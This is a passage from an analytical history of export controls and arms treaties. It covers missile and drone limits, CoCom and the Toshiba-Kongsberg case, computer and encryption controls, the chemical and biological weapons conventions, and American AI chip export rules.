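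Supporters of these changes argue that American restraint mainly helped competitors. The Washington Institute (2025) says that China, Turkey and others had "no such scruples" and filled the gap. Foreign makers may also sell drones without the conditions the United States attaches to its own. But Turkey belongs to the regime, and its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kg, far below the Category I threshold. Turkish firms could win many of those sales without breaking the rules. The argument fits China better, since analysts and journalists report that it exports Category I drones even though it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

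Because each government interprets the guidelines for itself, other members cannot easily show that the United States has broken them. But they can interpret the guidelines just as loosely for their own customers.

### The end of limits on South Korean missiles

The United States restricted South Korea's missiles through separate agreements, because the regime covers exports, not what members build for themselves. In 1979 South Korea accepted a maximum range of 180 km. The Arms Control Association says Washington agreed to 300 km in 2001 to bring South Korea into the regime, although CSIS dates this step to 1997. The limit rose to 800 km in 2012, enough to reach all of North Korea, and the two governments abolished it in 2021.

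The original limit lasted about two decades, longer than many controls on rivals, probably because South Korea depended on American protection. Supply-side controls had failed to stop North Korea from building missiles, and its growing arsenal helped end the restriction on South Korea by giving the United States less reason to hold back an ally that faced it.

### Missiles and drones outside state control

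In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a freighter carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen. The United States let the ship go because it had no legal grounds to seize the cargo. Yemen's army already owned Scuds. The Houthis, an armed movement that took the capital in 2014, later captured part of the army's arsenal, and Iran then sent them more missiles and drones. The Houthis have fired these weapons at Saudi Arabia, Israel and ships in the Red Sea.

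The threshold also fits many of today's weapons poorly. The governments that set it expected an inaccurate missile to need a heavy nuclear warhead, but cheap, precise guidance has made small explosive charges far more useful. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone carries roughly 50 kg, a tenth of the Category I payload threshold, and can fly well over 1,000 km. Its range still puts it in Category II, but Iran is not a member and has no obligation to restrict it. Russia, which is a member, has bought Iranian drones in large numbers and received ballistic missiles from North Korea, whose first Scuds were Soviet-made.

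## Computers and encryption

American officials limited the speed of the computers that firms could export, but they had to keep raising the limits because ordinary computers kept reaching them. The missile regime, by contrast, has kept its limits of 500 kg for payload and 300 km for range since 1987. The United States also restricted encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption was even harder to control because it is often software, which anyone can copy.

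### CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and other Communist states. By 1989 its members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO governments did not think they could match the Warsaw Pact's numbers of troops and weapons, so they relied on better technology. They would lose that advantage if the other side could buy the same technology.

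CoCom kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods. A member that wanted to sell a sensitive item to a Communist country had to request an exception, which any other member could block. But no treaty bound the members, and CoCom could not punish them. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a secretariat of about a dozen people with a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Each country relied on its customs officers and police to enforce the rules.

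A CoCom member could avoid a veto by exporting without asking for approval. In 1976 the American firm Cyril Bath applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused at first, then supported the sale because similar presses were available from France, and took the case to CoCom. French firms had exported theirs without CoCom's approval, but France never admitted it. CoCom rejected the American request, so Cyril Bath lost the sale even though the Soviet Union still got its presses.

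### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

An American spy ring led by John Walker warned the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. To make quieter propellers, the Soviets needed milling machines that could move a cutting tool in many directions, or *axes*, at once. CoCom's rules banned the sale of machine tools with three or more axes.

In 1980 a Soviet trade agency approached a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. The following year Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computers to guide them. Both companies told their governments that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Japanese officials did not notice that Toshiba Machine shipped a different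 model from the one on the licence.

The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes each as two storeys high and weighing more than 220 tonnes, which made them hard to hide. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines.

By one account, the trading firm's Moscow manager demanded money to keep quiet about the sale, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985 when nobody paid him. Pentagon officials said they had worked out that the sale took place from a series of clues. The public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

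Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Both governments moved to toughen their export laws the same year. In 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives of supplying parts and software after the sale of the machines. The three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale itself had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

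One Pentagon official estimated that Toshiba's sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion in new anti-submarine technology. Other estimates of the damage ranged so widely, from $1 billion to $100 billion, that none deserves much confidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian police had found that French, British, Italian and West German firms also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Stopping only Toshiba's sale might therefore have delayed quieter Soviet submarines by much less than the Pentagon official estimated.

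### How well CoCom worked

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) cites the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology when the bloc collapsed as evidence that CoCom had an effect. But central planning might have caused much of that backwardness without an embargo. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* judges that the controls succeeded, partly because the Communist states chose to trade little with the West.

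Computers show both the delay and its limits. The Soviet Union based its main line of mainframes on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, but did not produce them until the early 1970s. It also copied the Apple II personal computer. The National Academies noted in their study of jet engines that Soviet aircraft engineers made up for a lack of computing power with inventive mathematics.

CoCom ended in March 1994, after its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, gives members no veto over each other's exports. Members may also sell what another member has refused to sell.

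### American limits on fast computers

The United States measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1992 it defined a supercomputer as any machine that reached 195 MTOPS, but exporters needed a licence for much slower machines too. In September 1993 they needed one for any machine faster than 12.5 MTOPS, about the speed of a $1,000 home computer, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). Computer makers warned that their next models would flood the government with licence applications. After six weeks of lobbying, President Bill Clinton allowed exports of machines of up to 194 MTOPS without a licence.

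He also wanted to raise the supercomputer threshold to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan, the other main manufacturer, had coordinated its supercomputer exports with the United States since 1984 and objected to the Americans deciding alone. The two governments settled on 1,500 MTOPS, which took effect in February 1994, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994).

In January 1996 Clinton sorted countries into four groups. Firms could export freely to close allies and sell almost nothing to states such as Iran. The arguments were mostly about the third group, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. For these countries, exporters needed a licence above the following speeds (the last two dates are when the president announced the change):

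| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 |
| January 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure of speed.

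*Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that officials raised the limits because they considered the faster computers too widely available to control. These computers still had military uses. American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and by then the Chinese and Russian militaries could buy such computers without a licence. Officials had also relied on manufacturers' forecasts of their next mass-produced chips rather than on actual sales.

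Some buyers evaded the limits. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and after two years of negotiations it agreed to move them to a civilian centre. A Chinese military research institute bought an American computer through a Hong Kong distributor, then returned it in 1997. Congress required officials to check exported computers after delivery. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, including some for machines no longer fast enough to need a licence.

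### Why a fixed limit expires

Suppose ordinary computers run at speed *p*, the legal limit is *T*, and the speed of ordinary computers doubles every *d* years. After *t* years their speed is *p* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to *T* gives the time until ordinary machines reach the limit:

time until the limit expires = *d* × log₂(*T*/*p*)

If a limit on computer speed is set at ten times the speed of ordinary machines, and speeds double every 18 months, ordinary machines will reach it in 1.5 × log₂(10) years, or about five years. Doubling the limit adds only 18 months. A limit set at a hundred times the ordinary speed would last about ten years.

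A typical home computer in 1993 ran at about 12.5 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By McLoughlin and Fergusson's figures, most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which means speed doubled every 13 to 15 months. At that rate, ordinary computers would have reached a limit set at ten times their speed in about four years. The same problem affects any fixed performance threshold, including those in the American limits on AI chips since 2022.

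Once ordinary computers reach the speed limit set by export controls, officials must either raise the limit or require export licenses for millions of office computers. But a computer fast enough to design a weapon stays fast enough after it becomes common. A limit that officials keep raising can preserve a lead over rivals, but it cannot keep those rivals below any particular level of ability.

Buyers could also reach the limit sooner by linking several computers into a *cluster*. If *n* machines worked together perfectly, the formula would become *d* × log₂(*T*/(*n* × *p*)), and ten machines would immediately reach a limit of ten times the ordinary speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts ran at about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single computer was 28,000. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective.

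That verdict may be too harsh, because clusters were hard to use in practice. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that running one was harder than building it, since without a manufacturer's software the staff had to do much of the work by hand. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS because it would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. For a time, countries also had trouble getting around the limits by buying elsewhere. In 1998 GAO found that countries such as China could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and American firms reported losing no sales there to foreign rivals.

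It is less clear how much the delay mattered for nuclear weapons. Engineers had designed the first bombs with slide rules, and simulating a modern one takes secret data from past tests as well as a fast computer.

### Encryption as a munition

According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), until the 1970s the most advanced American encryption was secret and handled largely by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Then academics began publishing new methods, and in 1977 the government published a cipher for general use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Strong encryption nevertheless stayed on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, and exporters generally needed a separate licence for each transaction.

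From 1992 companies could export some encryption products more easily if the keys were no longer than 40 *bits*, or binary digits. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and a computer can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, which offsets one doubling of computer speed. In 1995 a French researcher found the key to a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape web browser. It took him eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

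In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Programmers in several countries helped write the second version, released in 1992, which used a 128-bit cipher designed in Switzerland. American investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported munitions, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. Volunteers abroad later scanned the printed code of another version and turned it back into working software.

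### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. It wanted manufacturers to put the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a strong 80-bit cipher, into telephones. Every chip would have its own key. Two government agencies would each hold half of it, and police with legal authority to tap a line could get both halves.

Each encrypted call began with a block of data that let the police recover the call's key. The chip at the other end worked only if the block passed a test. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the test relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then use the cipher at full strength while the police received a useless key. The search took less than an hour on average, which was too slow for most phone calls but practical for email.

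Clipper was also hard to sell. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the American government held, and few Americans wanted one either. The government abandoned the chip within a few years.

### The retreat from the export limits

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. His lawyers argued that computer code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it is censorship. The government answered that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas it expressed. A federal judge sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The full court then withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

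Meanwhile, the export limits had become harder to defend technically. From the end of 1996 companies could export products that used 56-bit ciphers such as DES, but only if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998, when the government was still reluctant to allow these exports, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a small digital-rights charity, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

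That autumn the government allowed exports of stronger encryption to banks, insurers and health companies in dozens of countries. In January 2000 it let companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the government.

### Why software was harder to control than machines

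The Soviet Union needed two manufacturers, a broker, false licence papers and several visits by foreign engineers to obtain and install its milling machines. It also needed spare parts and service for years, which gave Western governments later chances to interfere. By contrast, a foreigner who wanted PGP needed only one copy, which he could duplicate as often as he liked and run on an ordinary computer. Smuggled silkworm eggs had spread in much the same way, although the silkworms needed mulberry leaves. AI model weights are as easy to copy as PGP.

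Foreign programmers could write their own encryption, because the mathematics was in published papers and textbooks. They needed skill to avoid mistakes, but no rare material or special factory. The United States could stop its own companies from selling encryption programs abroad, but by the 1990s it could not keep the knowledge within its borders.

### What the encryption controls achieved

After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council concluded that one of the main purposes of the controls was to delay the spread and use of encryption. By that standard they had some success. American companies dominated the software market, and most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or email program. For much of the 1990s, foreign customers therefore got 40-bit versions, even though anyone determined enough could find PGP.

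The export limits left many ordinary users with weak encryption by default. This mattered to intelligence agencies because they collect information from many such users, not only from the most careful ones. Clipper, by contrast, showed how hard it was to get people to adopt a deliberately compromised product. The value of the intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against companies' lost sales or the harm to users whose messages were easier to steal. The National Research Council thought the balance was wrong, and in 1996 it called for policies that encouraged the wide use of encryption.

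### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the harm appeared 15 years after the controls ended. In the 1990s, websites had to support weak "export-grade" ciphers so that foreign browsers could connect to them. Many programs and servers kept this support long after anyone needed it.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack on the step in which a browser and a secure website agree on a cipher. An attacker who controlled part of the network between them could change the browser's request to one for an export-grade key. Because of a bug, several major browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted the weak 512-bit key that came back. The attacker could break that key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing, then read or change what passed between the user and the site. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates still supported such keys.

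Two months later researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on another way of agreeing on keys. This time the weakness was in the protocol itself, so even a browser that followed it correctly could be vulnerable. Most of the affected servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations on that number, an attacker could break each new connection in about a minute. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

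Engineers had built the weak ciphers into these systems to satisfy the export rules, and the ciphers remained after the rules were repealed. The rules were only partly to blame, since software makers had had 15 years to remove the ciphers and FREAK also needed a bug in the browser. By 2015 the ciphers endangered Americans as well as foreigners, and the NSA's public website was among those vulnerable to FREAK.

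## Chemical and biological weapons

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons forbid every member to have these weapons, whereas the United States kept using fast computers and strong encryption while it restricted their export. Almost every state has joined both treaties, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what inspection adds.

### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

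Poison gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It provided for no inspections and let members go on making and storing both. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate with the same kinds of weapon, so in effect they promised only not to use them first.

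Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use it against one another in battle.

### How the chemical ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. Members may not develop, make, store or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. An agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks that they comply.

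The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted use, such as farming or medicine, and in amounts that fit that use. The ban therefore covers a new poison as soon as someone makes it as a weapon, whereas American export limits on computer speed went out of date every few years. Inspectors still need lists of chemicals to know which factories to visit, and those lists can omit new chemicals.

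Verification begins when a new member declares its weapons, the plants that made them and a plan for destroying them. It also declares civilian factories that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. Inspectors then check these declarations on site. They monitored the destruction plants while these were running, and they visit a selection of civilian factories each year. In routine inspections, they go only to sites that the government has declared, which is the same weakness Iraq exploited in nuclear inspections.

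For undeclared sites, the treaty provides *challenge inspections*, which any member can demand at short notice anywhere on another member's territory. The accused government may shield secrets unrelated to the accusation, but it may not refuse the visit. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that requests one may expose its intelligence sources, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

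### Destroying the declared stockpiles

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that all stockpiles declared by its members had been destroyed, a total of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

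Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The United States finished 11 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline, partly because communities near the storage depots opposed burning the weapons. Other governments could tolerate the delay because inspectors could see how much was left.

### Syria

In August 2013 a nerve agent attack on Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed rebels. It agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention under American and Russian pressure and to avert air strikes, as Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed in 2014 and then destroyed.

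From 2014 on, the OPCW said it could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Its investigators found that both government forces and the Islamic State group had used chemical weapons, and by January 2026 they had identified the attackers in seven cases. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

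Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and archives. In 2025, inspectors found at least two places that Syria may have been obliged to declare, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type that had hit Ghouta. The government corrected the old declaration in June, adding a production plant, two stores and the hidden munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Members restored Syria's voting rights in July.

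In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria since 2014. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, the bombs were empty, and the OPCW had resolved only seven of 26 open questions about Syria's original declaration. The OPCW suspects about 100 sites beyond the 26 that Assad's government declared. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in early November a team identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

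Russia, Assad's longtime ally, says it has "reasonable doubts" about the findings against his government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The new government has reasons to blame the old one, but inspectors have seen the hidden munitions themselves.

Inspectors knew within about a year that Syria's declaration was unreliable, but they could not find the missing weapons until the government changed. Assad's forces kept enough to go on killing people. Still, neither they nor the armed groups that overran parts of the country could use the 1,300 tonnes that Assad gave up.

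### Poisonings and tear gas

In March 2018 a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A local woman later died after handling the discarded container of poison. The OPCW had verified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile only the previous autumn. It confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but did not say who had used it. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

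The poison used in Salisbury belonged to a family missing from the treaty's lists. In 2019 members added such poisons, the first change ever made to the lists. In August 2020 a related poison put the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in a coma. That poison was not on the updated lists either, although the treaty's general ban covered it. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories. Britain said they had helped develop the Salisbury poison and another that it believes killed Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). An assassin needs very little poison, so inspections designed to find military arsenals are unlikely to prevent such attacks.

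In 2024 and 2025 the OPCW also found tear gas in samples from the front lines in Ukraine. The treaty lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a weapon of war. The OPCW's reports did not identify who had used it.

### A biological ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969. Officials doubted their military value, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that the United States should not pioneer a cheap weapon that poorer states could copy.

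Britain proposed negotiating a biological ban separately because disputes over inspection were holding up a chemical one. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, making and storing biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and the United States, which had already given up its own biological weapons, did not insist. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In the 1980s members also agreed to exchange yearly reports, but many do not send them.

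Biological weapons are harder to inspect than chemical or nuclear ones. Inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile or account for plutonium by the kilogram, but living organisms multiply, so inspectors can tell little from a small stock about what a state could produce. Much of the equipment used to make biological weapons is also common in vaccine factories.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the ban. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 had predicted this kind of suspicion if nations kept their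 own atomic plants.

In April 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released bacteria that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but some American scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody had the right to inspect the site.

The programme stayed largely hidden until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that it had existed. Meselson and his colleagues then visited Sverdlovsk and showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. British and American experts toured some of the civilian institutes from 1991, but Russia never opened its military biological sites to them, so outsiders cannot confirm that all the work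 stopped.

### From the failed protocol to the talks of 2026

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to make declarations and accept site visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose companies' secrets and American biodefence research. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. Visits might easily have missed a small laboratory, but the Soviet Union would have had more trouble explaining a network as large as Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme.

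Members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group. The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by independent observer Richard Guthrie. The group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 and scheduled more sessions.

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the report's text. That figure may overstate how close the report is to completion, because no part is binding until members accept the whole. One of the hardest disputes is over trade. Some members want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others want to stay free to refuse exports, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing.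 The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) records a warning from Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, that without a deal the process "risks imploding". Guthrie has heard individual delegates ask whether a different forum might work better, and he thinks the Geneva Protocol would be the obvious choice. A deal would recommend bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation and set out what later discussions of verification might cover, but it would not create an inspectorate.

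### How hard the weapons have been to make

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, its own laboratories and members with science degrees. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but its attempted attacks with them caused no known deaths. Its chemical weapons worked, although less well than it hoped. In 1995 it used them in an attack on the Tokyo subway that killed 13 people and injured thousands.

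Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of its weapons. They concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to such a group than biological ones, and that the cult's strict hierarchy helped it start large projects but made it bad at judging their progress. Aum's failure may therefore owe as much to poor management as to the difficulty of the science, and the same was true of Libya's failure with centrifuges.

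States also had trouble making biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drew on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She argues that the necessary skill belonged to teams that had worked together for years, and that secrecy and political interference stopped such teams from learning. For example, a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had an existing site's written procedures but still needed experienced staff from elsewhere and years of adjustment.

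One skilled person with access to a good laboratory may be enough for a small attack. In 2001 contaminated letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them, but he died before trial. His decades of experience fit Ouagrham-Gormley's account, but the case also shows that a defence programme can train the kind of attacker it is meant to protect against.

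Critics of this reassuring history argue that newer tools make biological weapons easier to develop. Companies now make DNA to order, so a buyer may not need a natural sample of a virus. In 2002 an American team announced that it had built a working virus from purchased DNA. AI systems can also give advice that once came from experienced colleagues. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on a written test of practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialities. In August 2026 the chairman of the Geneva talks cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature.

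Sceptics point out that the 2002 team already had rare practical skills, and that answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. Neither point shows that the barrier will last. Good advice after each failure could shorten the trial and error through which people acquire tacit knowledge, and automated equipment could replace some of the handwork. Aum's experience in the 1990s is therefore weak evidence of what a similar group could do with newer tools. Firms that sell DNA are a possible point of control, and many screen their orders, but mostly under voluntary arrangements.

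### Why the bans have partly succeeded

Chemical and biological weapons had low military value, which helps explain why strong states gave them up. Soldiers could protect themselves against gas with masks, wind could blow it back, and diseases act too slowly for most battles. This explanation fits Nixon's decision well, but it does not explain why the United States and the Soviet Union kept so many chemical weapons for decades, or why Soviet leaders expanded their biological programme when they already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Assad's army also evidently found gas useful against people without masks.

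Fear of retaliation explains much of when chemical weapons have been used. Ethiopia, unlike the major powers of the Second World War, could not answer gas with gas. A threat of air strikes also pushed Syria into the treaty, though it did not stop later attacks. The threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent against biological weapons, because an attack may pass for a natural outbreak and the victim may not know whom to strike. Fear of retaliation in kind also cannot explain why countries disarm, since they would need to keep their weapons to retaliate that way.

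The political scientist Richard Price emphasises moral stigma in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argues that the cruelty of gas cannot by itself explain why people came to treat it as uncivilised while accepting other terrible weapons. Governments act as though the stigma could harm them. Nuclear powers display their missiles, but Syria denied using gas and the Soviet Union hid its biological programme. Conventional weapons killed far more Syrians than gas did, yet the United States threatened air strikes in 2013 over the use of gas.

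The stigma against chemical weapons did not protect Iranians in the 1980s, when many governments preferred Iraq to Iran and responded mildly to Iraq's gas attacks. The stigma against biological weapons is probably at least as strong, but the largest known violation of either treaty was the Soviet biological programme. Other governments could not punish the Soviet Union because they could not prove the violation.

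Verification could help with that problem, and the chemical treaty has a better record of removing weapons than the biological one. Assad's government hid part of its chemical arsenal from inspectors, but the Soviet Union, which faced no inspections under the biological treaty, hid a whole biological weapons industry. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of inspections, though, because chemical inspections began after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks. Soviet leaders in 1972 might have refused any biological treaty that included inspectors.

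Biological weapons have also spread less than many people feared, even without inspections. Guthrie gives the convention much of the credit, though the difficulty of making the weapons probably helped. Inspections let governments trust one another to destroy their chemical stockpiles, but they don't explain why most governments never built chemical or biological weapons.

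## Export controls on AI chips and the spread of AI models

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and many of the machines that make them, and it has rewritten the rules almost every year. The controls are not backed by a treaty or inspectors. They apply mainly to hardware, but AI models can spread in other ways.

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, which engineers count in *floating-point operations* (FLOP). They call the necessary computing power *compute*. Training produces a set of numbers, the *model weights*, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

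### The chokepoints

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Each chip needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory that feed it data quickly, and two South Korean companies and one American one make nearly all of it. Factories print the finest patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells.

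Much of this chain lies outside the United States, but the *foreign direct product rule* lets the American government require a licence for a foreign-made item if its maker used American software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some, so the government can forbid TSMC to make certain chips for a Chinese customer. It also needs its allies' help. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of other chipmaking machines.

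### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau licenses exports for the Commerce Department. A chip needed a licence only if it crossed two performance thresholds, one for how fast it did arithmetic and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 crossed both. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. It later slowed the connections of its next chip, the H100, in the same way and sold the slowed version as the H800.

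In October 2023 the bureau stopped using connection speed as a test and relied on *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Another test also considered the chip's area, to stop buyers from getting the same power from many small chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP just below 2,400, one of the new thresholds.

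| Chip | TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---:|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,990 | Made for China, restricted in October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Made for China, restricted in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Made for China, halted in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

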